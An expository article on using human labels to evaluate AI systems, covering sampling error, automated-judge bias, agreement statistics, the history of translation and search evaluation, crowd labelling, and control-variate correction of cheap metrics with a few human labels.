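# Human Labels as Ground Truth for AI Evaluation: What They Cost, Why They Do Not Scale, and How a Few of Them Can Correct Automated Judges

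## What a human label measures and what an evaluation estimates

Human evaluation of AI systems means having people judge a system's outputs and scoring the system by their judgements. A person reads a summary, a translation or a customer-service transcript and records whether it is correct, or which of two answers is better. Each recorded verdict is a human label. Developers use human labels to measure how good a system is and to check automated judges, which are programs, now usually language models, that label outputs in place of a person. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect while machine verdicts are cheap, so a team that can afford many thousands of machine verdicts may have only a few hundred human labels. Much of the subject concerns what a team can learn from those few hundred labels.

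Multiple-choice exams don't need human raters because they have an answer key, but open-ended outputs have no key. Two good summaries of the same document may share hardly a sentence, and a program that counts the words a summary shares with a stored reference summary will give one of them a lower score just because it is worded differently. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that work on generated text has to rely on human evaluation because the automatic metrics then in use correlated poorly with human judgments.

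The difficulty also arises for AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. For each task, the benchmark stores the correct final state of the customer database. A company that deploys the same agent to serve real customers has no such record, so it must rely on a person or an automated judge to read the transcript.

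### How a labelling procedure defines "correct"

A label depends on what the organisers told the rater. Elangovan and colleagues repeat an example from earlier research on crowd work, the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Raters soon ask whether the dog must be a real animal, whether half a dog counts, and how to label a wolf. Two careful raters who settle these points differently will produce different labels without either making a mistake. A labelling procedure therefore needs instructions, a choice of raters, and a rule for settling disagreement, and it defines which labels count as correct.

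Im and a colleague who had no part in designing the study separately labelled 120 episodes, each covering one customer's request from start to finish. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each episode: whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the company's policy, and whether it had changed the database when, and only when, it should have. They saw the policy, the transcript and the database changes, but not which model had produced the episode or how any automated judge had rated it. Written exception rules covered awkward endings, such as a transfer to a human agent.

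The rules still did not cover every case. At the final meeting, the annotators had to decide how to label episodes in which the customer confirms a change and then leaves before the agent has made it. They decided that the agent had failed, which settled seven episodes. On the policy question, they had at first agreed on only 65.0% of episodes, so they met, decided that an agent that breaks policy and then repairs the damage counts as compliant, and each labelled all 120 episodes again. Both then labelled more episodes compliant, even though the agents' behaviour was the same, because the annotators had changed the definition of compliance.

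Teams settle disagreement between annotators in different ways. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a project that collects students' reports on their own chatbot conversations, two coders discussed each case until they agreed. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, had two annotators label a pilot set blind, revised its guideline until their agreement was stable, and had domain experts settle the remaining disputes in the full labelling. Both methods yield one label per output, which is where statistical work usually starts. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assume that raters either agree or resolve their disagreements by a protocol fixed in advance. They take the resulting labels as ground truth, which means the evaluation treats them as correct by definition. Human labels can be wrong, but an evaluation needs some convention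 like this to define what it is estimating.

### Sampling error

For a given procedure, the true score is the share of all outputs of interest that the procedure would mark as good. Nobody observes this number. For example, a company cares about every answer its chatbot will give this year but labels only a few hundred of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly proposes treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unwritten population of questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) also treats an evaluation score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. Sampling error is the part of the noise that comes from which outputs happened to be drawn, since another random sample would have contained different outputs and given a different score.

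Its typical size follows from a short calculation. Write θ for the true score, and code each human label as 1 for good and 0 for bad. A label Y on a randomly drawn output equals 1 with probability θ, so its average is θ. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of Y² is θ as well. The variance of Y is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives θ − θ² = θ(1 − θ). Variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of n labels has variance nθ(1 − θ). Dividing the sum by n turns it into a proportion and divides the variance by n². Hence

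standard error = √( θ(1 − θ) / n ).

In practice, we use the observed proportion in place of θ. Unless the sample is too small, the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. If we drew many samples and computed this range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true score.

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. With a true score of 60%, 200 labels give plus or minus 6.8 percentage points, 800 give 3.4, and 3,200 give 1.7. Even these figures assume that the outputs are independent. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, was 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 without it.

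### Bias, and an example to carry forward

Bias is error that does not shrink as the sample grows. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high will do so every time someone steps on it. Judge bias is an automated judge's average verdict minus the average human label on the same outputs.

Two numbers describe how a judge errs on pass-or-fail labels. Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. Take a system whose true score is 60%, and a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The judge passes nine tenths of the good outputs and, wrongly, three tenths of the bad ones, so its pass rate is

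0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66.

Suppose the judge labels 10,000 outputs that no person has looked at, the judge-only set, and passes 66% of them. The formula for the standard error gives an interval of plus or minus 0.9 points, from 65.1% to 66.9%, and the true score of 60% lies well outside it. With only 100 outputs and the same pass rate, the interval would be plus or minus 9.3 points, which is wide enough to include 60%. Collecting more verdicts narrows the interval but does not correct the judge's error.

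Now suppose that people have labelled a separate random sample of 200 outputs and found 120 good and 80 bad. On their own these labels give 60% plus or minus 6.8 points. The judge has also rated these 200 outputs, which makes them a calibration sample, a small set that carries both kinds of label. To keep the arithmetic clean, let the judge err on them at exactly its usual rates:

| | Human label: good | Human label: bad | Total |
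|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 108 | 24 | 132 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Adding the squared bias to the squared standard error and taking the square root combines the two sources of error into one figure. This total error is 6.0 points for the 10,000 verdicts, nearly all of it bias, and 3.5 points for the 200 human labels. About 66 human labels would have about the same total error as the 10,000 verdicts, at least for a judge this biased. Matching the width of the judge's interval would take about 10,700 human labels.

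The bias also depends on the true score of the system under test. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with these error rates overrates any system whose true score is below 75% and underrates any system above it. At 75% the errors cancel, because the tenth of good outputs it rejects and the three tenths of bad outputs it accepts each make up 7.5% of the total. A system with a true score of 90% would get 84% from this judge. Its true score is 30 points higher than the 60% system's, but the judge's scores differ by only 18, so comparing raw pass rates does not reliably remove the bias.

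Real judges can be much further off. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) ran 33 configurations of language-model judges on AI responses to workplace tasks. Workers with experience in the occupation had rated the same responses and found 61.1% of them acceptable. The judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Most of the judges ranked the responses somewhat as the workers did, but a judge can rank well and still score everything too high or too low. If a worker scores five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge scores them 1 to 5 in the same order, their rankings match perfectly. But if a summary needs a 7 to be acceptable, the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none.

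Running a judge twice does not reveal its bias either. The main judge in Im's study repeated its verdict on 98.2% of episodes. Compared with the human labels for task correctness, it wrongly passed an estimated 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%, a judge bias of about 38 percentage points.

### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

Published checks on judges most often report the agreement rate, the share of outputs on which two labellers give the same label, and most do not report bias. In the table above, the agreement rate is (108 + 56)/200, or 82%.

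An agreement rate can be high for uninteresting reasons. Two coins tossed together match half the time, and two raters who both say "yes" to nearly everything will match nearly always. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a real case from veterinary medicine. Two examiners each looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether the dog was fit for breeding:

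| | Examiner 2: yes | Examiner 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

They agreed on 53 eyes of 60, or 88%. Cohen's kappa asks how much of this goes beyond what chance would produce. If each examiner had handed out the same number of yeses and noes at random, both would have said yes with probability (58/60) × (53/60) and both no with probability (2/60) × (7/60), which add up to 0.858. With p for the observed agreement and c for the chance agreement,

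κ = (p − c)/(1 − c) = (0.883 − 0.858)/(1 − 0.858) = 0.18.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value here reflects real disagreement. Eight eyes received a "no" from at least one examiner, but only one of the eight received it from both.

Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the table so that yes and no were about equally common, but kept the number of disagreements at seven, kappa was 0.77. After Im's annotators redefined policy compliance, their agreement rate rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, but kappa stayed near 0.31 because both were now saying "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement. It is therefore risky to compare kappas across datasets, or to read an agreement rate without a kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges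 and found that about 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, went with a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people had called a tie.

Agreement and kappa both count mistakes without regard to direction, but the bias in an estimated score depends on the difference between wrong passes and wrong fails. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about statutes, compared a language-model judge with human raters and found 88.3% agreement, or a kappa of 0.74. But the judge wrongly failed 10.8% of the answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%, so it reported a score of 62.1% where the human raters gave 72.0%. Im tested a stronger judge on the task-correctness question and found agreement on only about 74% of episodes, with 13.1% wrong passes and 13.2%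 wrong fails. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, the judge's average was almost exactly right. When Im added the company's policy to the judge's prompt, there were no wrong passes, but wrong fails rose to 42.0% and the average was 42 points too low.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) reports that teams usually collect some expert ratings, check that the judge's agreement with them meets a threshold, then discard the ratings and report only the judge's scores. On the statute questions, the judge would have passed an 85% threshold, and its ten-point error would have gone uncorrected.

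### Two meanings of "calibrating" a judge

Researchers often say they have calibrated a judge against human labels, which can mean either correcting its average score or adjusting its individual verdicts. Correcting the average changes only the reported score and leaves each verdict as it was. *ShiJianBench* adjusted the verdicts by rewriting the judge's prompt with the help of 300 expert-settled episodes, then measured agreement on the same 300, which tends to overstate how well the new prompt works. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) left the prompts alone and passed each judge's scores through isotonic regression, a fitted curve that can bend but never slopes downward, so that a strict judge's scores moved up towards those of an expert panel.

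A method can estimate an average correctly and still fail to predict individual ratings. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, gives the example of a corrector that ignores its input and always returns the population mean, which makes its average perfect but its score useless for any single item. Lyu and Thompson found nearly this in their data. Isotonic regression brought the average bias of every judge with near-complete data to within 0.003 points on a nine-point scale, yet the adjusted scores accounted for at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. For the overall share of acceptable responses, a constant fitted to the human labels did about as well without any judge. A correct average score also doesn't guarantee a correct pass rate. When they counted how many of the mean-adjusted scores reached the bar of 7, the resulting share was typically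 still off by 10.7 percentage points.

A team that wants to flag individual bad answers needs more accurate verdicts, but a team that wants the true score needs only an accurate average. In the running example, the judge's 10,000 verdicts give a precise but biased estimate of 66%, while the 200 human labels give an unbiased estimate with a wide margin of error. Because the judge also scored those 200 outputs, the team can compare the two sets of labels to see how the judge errs. The open question is how to use that comparison to correct the 66%, and how much of the judge's precision remains after the correction.

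## Human judgement as the yardstick for machine output, to 2017

Researchers used human ratings to evaluate machine output long before programs could do the rating. They started with machine translation, where a sentence has no single correct answer. In 1964 the president of the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise three government agencies on machine translation. The journal Science (1967) reported that the committee doubted machines would match human translators, so much so that it did not recommend funding more research.

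### Rating translations by hand

*An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966), an appendix to ALPAC's report, separated intelligibility (whether a reader can understand the translation) from fidelity (whether it keeps the sense of the original). The experiment used 144 sentences drawn at random from a Russian book, each in six English translations, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen people who read scientific Russian rated the translations. Each rater scored all 144 sentences but saw each in only one translation.

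Raters scored intelligibility on a nine-point scale with a written description of every point. A 5, for example, meant that the general idea came through only after considerable study. To measure fidelity, raters read the translation and then the original, and scored how much the original added, as an indirect measure of what the translation had lost. The students read a careful English version instead of the original.

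The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Scores varied so much between sentences that some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones. Carroll concluded that a reliable average needs a fairly large sample of sentences and at least three or four raters. Each rater needed three 90-minute sessions, and rating all 864 translated sentences took 162 hours, or about eleven minutes per sentence.

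The Russian readers' ratings separated the translations no better than the students' did, which suggested that raters need not know the source language if they have a trusted translation to compare with. The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) came to rely on such raters in the 1990s, after trying experts. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) report in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that a panel of professional translators graded the output in the 1992 evaluation as if a human translator had written it. Few experts could give up a week or more for this, and those who did found it hard to agree, so ARPA abandoned the panel.

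In its replacement, English speakers answered two narrower questions on five-point scales. For adequacy, they judged how much of the information in each fragment of a professional translation, usually shorter than a sentence, they could find in the machine's output. For fluency, they judged whether each sentence of the output read like good English, without seeing the professional translation. In January 1994, thirty evaluators made an average of 769 judgements each in one day, including answers to a multiple-choice comprehension test.

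Carroll's averaged ratings for intelligibility and fidelity correlated almost perfectly, but ARPA's measures sometimes diverged. Among the systems translating from Japanese, LINGSTAT had the highest comprehension score and the lowest scores for both fluency and adequacy. The best system therefore depended on which question the organisers asked the raters. White and colleagues also found that scores varied significantly with the evaluator, the text, its subject area and its position in the booklet.

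### BLEU and validation by correlation

A team that changes its translation system every day cannot assemble thirty evaluators each time. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed a score that a program can compute from stored professional translations. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference translation. A word or sequence earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it, so that repeating "the" does not help. With p₁ to p₄ for the four matching shares, c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference,

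BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter. Without B, a system could raise its score by leaving out everything it was unsure of.

Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the new budget on Monday". Ignoring capital letters, three possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
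|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the budget on Monday | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| The committee rejected the new budget on Monday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| On Monday the panel passed the new budget | 6/8 | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 1 | 0 |

The output that reverses the meaning gets the best score, and a fair paraphrase gets zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. BLEU was meant for whole test sets. It adds up the matches over all sentences before computing the shares, and it can use several reference translations to allow for different wordings. Papineni and colleagues expected single-word matches to reflect adequacy and longer ones to reflect fluency.

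"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" tested the metric against people's ratings of translations from Chinese by three machine systems and two human translators. Across the five, BLEU's correlation was 0.99 with the ratings of native English speakers and 0.96 with those of native Chinese speakers who also knew English. This became the standard way to validate a metric: researchers score several systems with it, have people rate the same systems, and correlate the scores with the ratings.

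A high correlation between a metric and human ratings is weaker evidence than it looks when it comes from a few very different systems. For example, a metric that gives every human translation a 1 and every machine translation a 0 has a correlation of 0.95 with Carroll's six average intelligibility ratings from students, even though it gives every machine the same score.

Averaging raises the correlation as well. Suppose that a sentence's human rating and its metric score each equal the system's overall quality plus a deviation specific to that sentence, and that the two deviations are unrelated. Write V for the variance of quality between systems and E for the variance of each deviation. The correlation over single sentences is then V/(V + E). Averaging over m sentences divides the variance of the deviations by m, so the correlation over systems is

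V / (V + E/m).

If E is nine times V, the same metric has a correlation of only 0.10 on single sentences but 0.98 across systems with 500 sentences each. If the systems are closer in quality, so that V is a hundredth as large, the correlation across systems falls to 0.36 with the same number of sentences. A metric can therefore reliably distinguish human output from machine output and still be of little use for choosing between two good systems.

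The calculation also assumes that the metric is not biased towards particular kinds of system. If one system's phrasing happens to match the references, its score will be too high on every test set, and testing on more sentences will not correct this. ARPA's organisers had the same concern about human raters. They chose the length of the adequacy fragments to avoid favouring either statistical systems, which might do better on short strings, or systems built on grammatical rules, which might do better on whole clauses.

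### Search engines and the disagreement between assessors

To score a search engine, someone has to decide which documents are relevant to a query, and people disagree a great deal about relevance. Since 1992, the main testing ground has been the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In its classic task, each participating system ranked documents from the same collection for about 50 topics a year. Nobody could read the whole collection, so the organisers merged the top 100 documents from each system's list into a pool for each topic. An assessor, usually the person who had written the topic, marked every document in the pool relevant or not relevant, and documents outside the pool counted as not relevant. Over the first eight years the pools averaged 1,464 documents per topic, which makes about 73,000 judgements a year, or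 some 75 working days at two judgements a minute. Researchers could reuse the labels to score new systems.

Critics objected that judgements varied too much between assessors to be a basis for evaluation. Voorhees replied in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that TREC exists to compare systems, so disagreement matters only if it changes which system scores higher. Voorhees tested this on 48 topics from TREC-4, the conference's fourth round. For each topic, two more assessors judged a sample of the documents that the first assessor had already labelled, and NIST used 14 assessors in all. Two assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant, depending on the pair.

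Picking one of the three assessors for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ (about 8 × 10²²) possible sets of labels. Voorhees drew a sample of these sets, ranked the TREC-4 systems under each one, and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.938, according to NIST, so on average about 3% of pairs were in opposite orders.

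A small example shows how system rankings can stay the same despite so much disagreement. TREC's usual measure, average precision, takes the fraction of results that are relevant, counting from the top down to each relevant document, and averages these fractions. Suppose a topic has two relevant documents. System A ranks them first and fourth, which gives (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75, and system B ranks them second and fifth, which gives (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45. If a second assessor rejects the document that both systems ranked higher of the two, A's score drops to 1/4 = 0.25 and B's to 1/5 = 0.20. Both scores fall by more than half, but A is still ahead.

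Voorhees warned that absolute scores are not meaningful, because they change with the assessor. The experiment therefore does not show that human labels can give a company its chatbot's true score. Voorhees also advised that a small, fair set of judgements is always preferable to a larger set that may be biased. That advice does apply to chatbots, and the comparison between 200 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from a biased judge also favoured the smaller set.

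The finding about rankings has held up on newer material, with an exception that matters for current systems. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had retrieval researchers relabel part of a 2019 TREC collection of short passages, with two new annotators per query. The overlap between annotators was only 0.15, yet tau was 0.897. (They list Voorhees's tau as 0.890, a little below NIST's figure.) But some individual models fell well down the ranking under the new labels, often ones built on commercial language models or trained on their output. When Parry and colleagues scored the human annotators as if they were search systems, the annotators reached about 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best existing systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. With scores this close, the labels are of little use for distinguishing a better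 system from one that has learned the original assessors' preferences.

### Paid online workers against experts

The organisers of the TREC and ARPA evaluations recruited and instructed their own assessors. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, offered labels from anonymous workers at a fraction of the cost. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested it on five language tasks that already had expert labels. They collected ten labels for each item and combined them by averaging or majority vote.

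| Task | Labels | Total cost | Cents per label | Ten workers combined, against the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 7,000 | $2.00 | 0.03 | correlation 0.69 |
| Rate how similar two words are | 300 | $0.20 | 0.07 | correlation 0.95 |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 8,000 | $8.00 | 0.10 | 89.7% correct |
| Decide which of two events came first | 4,620 | $13.86 | 0.30 | 94% correct |
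| Choose the meaning of "president" | 1,770 | $1.76 | 0.10 | 99.4% correct |

The study's 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total. For the word "president", the workers' majority label differed from the expert label only once, in a case where the expert label wrongly identified the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

The best-known figure from Snow and colleagues' study, that four non-experts match one expert, comes only from the task of rating headlines. Six experts had rated each headline for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was. Each expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other five at 0.60, averaged over the seven scales. A single non-expert's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43, and the average of four non-experts' ratings at 0.61. The number of non-experts needed to match one expert ranged from two for anger, disgust and sadness to nine for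 surprise, and for fear even ten were not enough.

Averaging over workers, like averaging over sentences, cancels independent errors. If the errors of any two workers have correlation r, the average of k workers has 1/k + (1 − 1/k)r times the error variance of one worker. With r = 0.2, four workers reduce the variance to 40% of one worker's, but adding more can never reduce it below 20%, because averaging does not remove a misunderstanding that all the workers share.

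Snow and colleagues also used expert labels to correct the workers' labels. They estimated how often each worker said "yes" when the expert answer was yes and when it was no, and weighted the votes accordingly. If a worker has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, a "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.3 = 3, while a "no" divides them by 0.7/0.1 = 7. A worker who guesses at random has no influence, and the votes of one who is usually wrong count in reverse. The weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the ordering of events. Each test used expert labels on 95% of the items to set the weights for the remaining 5%, so these gains do not show how few expert labels would be enough.

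By 2017 most language researchers treated human labels as the truth, paid crowd workers for them where the task allowed it, and used automatic metrics such as BLEU for daily work. Teams used either a metric or crowd labels, and nobody routinely used a few human labels to correct a metric's average. In 2018 researchers began combining the two with control variates, a statistical method. Experts later re-rated translations, and their ratings cast doubt on the crowd labels themselves.

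## The first statistical correction and the first doubts about crowd labels, 2018 to 2021

A control variate is a measurement that correlates with the one we want to average and whose own average we already know. Statisticians had long used control variates to make simulations more precise. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied the method to evaluating generated text, and to their knowledge they were the first to do so. They wanted to estimate the average human label, which is expensive to collect, and used cheap scores from an automatic metric such as BLEU as the control variate.

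They first showed that such metrics are unreliable on single outputs. They took answers from several question-answering systems on MS MARCO, a public collection of questions with reference answers, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether each answer was correct. The metric was ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the words it shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56% were correct according to the workers but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L. One system gave a good definition of onomatopoeia but scored 0.23 because the reference answer used other words. For that system, the correlation between ROUGE-L and the human labels over single answers was only 0.31, although the metric agreed well with human judgement when they compared whole systems.

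### Deriving the estimator

Suppose a system has written 10,000 summaries and a metric has scored them all, so that we know the metric's average over the whole set. People have labelled a random sample of n summaries. Write Y for the human label on a summary, G for its metric score, and m for the metric's average over all 10,000. If the sampled summaries score higher on the metric than the full set does, the sample probably contains too many good summaries by luck, and the average human label is probably too high. The estimator subtracts part of the excess:

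estimate = (average of Y) − λ × (average of G − m).

Both averages are over the labelled sample. The tuning weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the metric. For example, suppose people approve 64% of 200 summaries, and the metric averages 0.48 on those 200 but 0.45 on all 10,000. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 0.64 − 0.8 × (0.48 − 0.45) = 0.616, or 61.6%.

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Over repeated random samples, the sample mean of G averages m, so the bracketed term averages zero, leaving the average of Y, which is the true score. This holds even if the metric is badly biased. If it scores every summary 0.1 too high, m is also 0.1 too high, and the error cancels.

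The choice of λ affects only the variance. For one labelled summary, the corrected value is Y − λ(G − m), and m is a constant. Write Cov(Y, G) for the covariance, which is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their own averages. Then the variance of the corrected value is

Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, G) + λ² Var(G).

As a function of λ this is a parabola with a single lowest point. Its slope, −2 Cov(Y, G) + 2λ Var(G), is zero at

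λ* = Cov(Y, G) / Var(G).

This is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts the human label from the metric score. Putting λ* back into the variance gives

Var(Y) − Cov(Y, G)² / Var(G) = Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ = Cov(Y, G) / √(Var(Y) Var(G)) is the correlation between label and score. Averaging over n independent labels divides this by n. The human labels alone have variance Var(Y)/n, so the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ².

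So n(1 − ρ²) labels with the metric give as precise an estimate as n labels without it. The metric saves a fraction ρ² of the labels, and *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025), which uses the same derivation with language-model judges, calls this fraction the human annotation saving ratio. Because the correlation is squared, weak metrics save few labels. With a correlation of 0.31, a team needs 904 labels instead of 1,000, and with 0.5 it needs 750. Halving the number takes a correlation of about 0.71.

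This formula uses the correlation over single outputs. The hypothetical metric from the discussion of BLEU, with a correlation of 0.98 across systems but 0.10 on single sentences, would save 1% of the labels. The near-perfect correlations that researchers had published for metrics since 2002 were therefore almost useless for estimating how many labels a team could save.

A team has to estimate λ* from its own labelled sample. The estimate need not be exact, because any weight between zero and 2λ* gives a lower variance than the human labels alone. Estimating the weight and the score from the same labels introduces a small bias, but Chaganty and colleagues proved that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so in a sample of reasonable size the bias is negligible by comparison.

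### The same estimator in survey sampling

Survey statisticians have long known this as the regression estimator, and they call the version with an estimated m double sampling or two-phase sampling. *Chapter 11 Two-phase random sampling*, from a sampling textbook, uses the example of measuring carbon in soil. Laboratory analysis is accurate but expensive, while a field sensor is cheap but less accurate. The surveyor takes sensor readings at many places, sends soil from a random subset of those places to the laboratory, and uses the formula above with the average of all sensor readings as m.

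The average of the sensor readings has a sampling error of its own. With N cheap measurements, n expensive ones among them, and a very large population, the textbook's variance formula reduces to

Var(Y) × [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N ].

If N equals n, this is Var(Y)/n, so using the metric does not reduce the variance. Chaganty and colleagues stress that a team must run the metric on many more outputs than people have labelled. But N does not have to be enormous. With 200 labels, 10,000 metric scores and ρ² = 0.5, the second term adds only 2% to the variance. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) both point out that prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method that researchers now use to correct language-model judges, is a later form of the same estimator.

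### How noisy annotators limit the saving

Two workers often give the same summary different ratings. A metric may be able to predict which summaries are better, but it cannot predict which worker will happen to rate a given summary. Chaganty and colleagues therefore split the variance of a label in two. Write F for the average label that a summary would get from an unlimited number of workers. One part of the variance comes from differences in F between summaries, and the other from workers' scatter around F. Let γ be the second part divided by the first, and let r be the correlation between the metric and F. They define data efficiency as the variance without the metric divided by the variance with it, and show that

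data efficiency = (1 + γ) / (1 − r² + γ).

The scatter lowers the metric's squared correlation with a single worker's label to ρ² = r²/(1 + γ). Substituting this into the earlier formula, 1/(1 − ρ²), gives the same expression.

A weak metric and noisy workers each cap the saving. If workers never disagreed, γ would be zero and the efficiency 1/(1 − r²), so a metric with r = 0.5 could not exceed 1.33. If the metric predicted F perfectly, the efficiency would still be only (1 + γ)/γ. Chaganty and colleagues measured γ for several questions, and the ceilings in the last column follow from it:

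| What workers judged | γ | Efficiency with a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of a summary | 1.23 | 1.8 |
| Overall quality of a summary | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Correctness of an answer, according to any source paragraph | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| Redundancy in a summary | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Edits needed to improve a summary | 0.36 | 3.8 |

For most of these questions, even a perfect metric would save only around half of the labels.

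The metrics of 2018 fell far short of these ceilings. Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgements on MS MARCO answers and on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They tested BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (another metric that compares words) and VecSim, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares those. When they used VecSim to estimate the overall quality of one system's news summaries, the data efficiency was 1.06. This means that 943 labels combined with the metric gave as precise an estimate as 1,000 labels alone, which saves about $8.50 at 15 cents a label. On the question-answering task, replacing VecSim with a version of ROUGE raised the efficiency for one system from 1.03 to 1.16. Overall, they put the typical saving in labels at 7% to 13%.

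Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator using the same labels and scores has a lower worst-case variance than the control-variate estimator. They did so by showing that it is the best possible estimator in a case where labels and scores are normally distributed. The proof assumes that labels on different outputs are unrelated, so modeling individual workers' habits might still reduce the variance. Otherwise, a team that wants a larger saving needs a better metric or more consistent labels.

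They also simulated both improvements. Removing the noise between workers gave the existing metrics efficiencies of 1.42 to 1.69, and a perfect metric with the existing noise gave 2.38 to 7.25. The upper end of the second range is probably too optimistic, because their "perfect metric" was the average of the two or three labels they had for each output, so it shared some of its noise with the labels it was supposed to predict.

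### Improving the question put to annotators

The last row of the table comes from a different task, in which workers edited a summary to improve its language instead of only rating it from 1 to 3. The label was the amount of editing. The change cut γ to about a third of its value for overall quality. For the news summariser whose efficiency had been 1.06, VecSim now gave an efficiency of 1.15.

Editing a summary costs about 40 cents, compared with 15 cents for an overall rating. As a multiple of the variance in quality among summaries, the variance of a single label is 1 + γ, which is 2.00 for the overall rating and 1.36 for editing. A team would therefore need about a third fewer labels for the same relative precision, but each would cost 2.7 times as much. The total cost would rise by about 80%, so lower noise alone does not justify editing. Chaganty and colleagues also caution that changing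 the task changes the ground truth. For instance, a dull summary without mistakes needs no editing, but a reader might still give it a low rating.

Some of their other changes cost little or nothing. Workers were more consistent on a three-point scale than on a five-point one. Those who had to edit a summary also gave more consistent ratings. On the question-answering task, asking workers to highlight the passage that supported their verdict substantially improved the labels at no extra cost.

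The workers also found mistakes in the reference answers, which ROUGE compares with a system's answers. They judged only 73.5% of the reference answers correct, two percentage points more than for the best system's answers. Chaganty and colleagues inspected 30 of the reference answers that workers had rejected and found that the workers were right about roughly 95% of them, so on this task the crowd labels were more trustworthy than the reference answers.

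### Professional translators against other raters

The method estimates the average of F, which is what this group of workers would say on average, including any mistakes they share. The estimate is still statistically unbiased if the whole group prefers the wrong translations.

In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) noted that the studies favouring crowd workers had used older translation systems, and that their findings might not carry over to better ones. Almost anyone can see that a machine translation full of obvious mistakes is worse than a human one, but when both read smoothly, the rater has to notice that a word has the wrong sense or that a sentence contradicts the previous paragraph.

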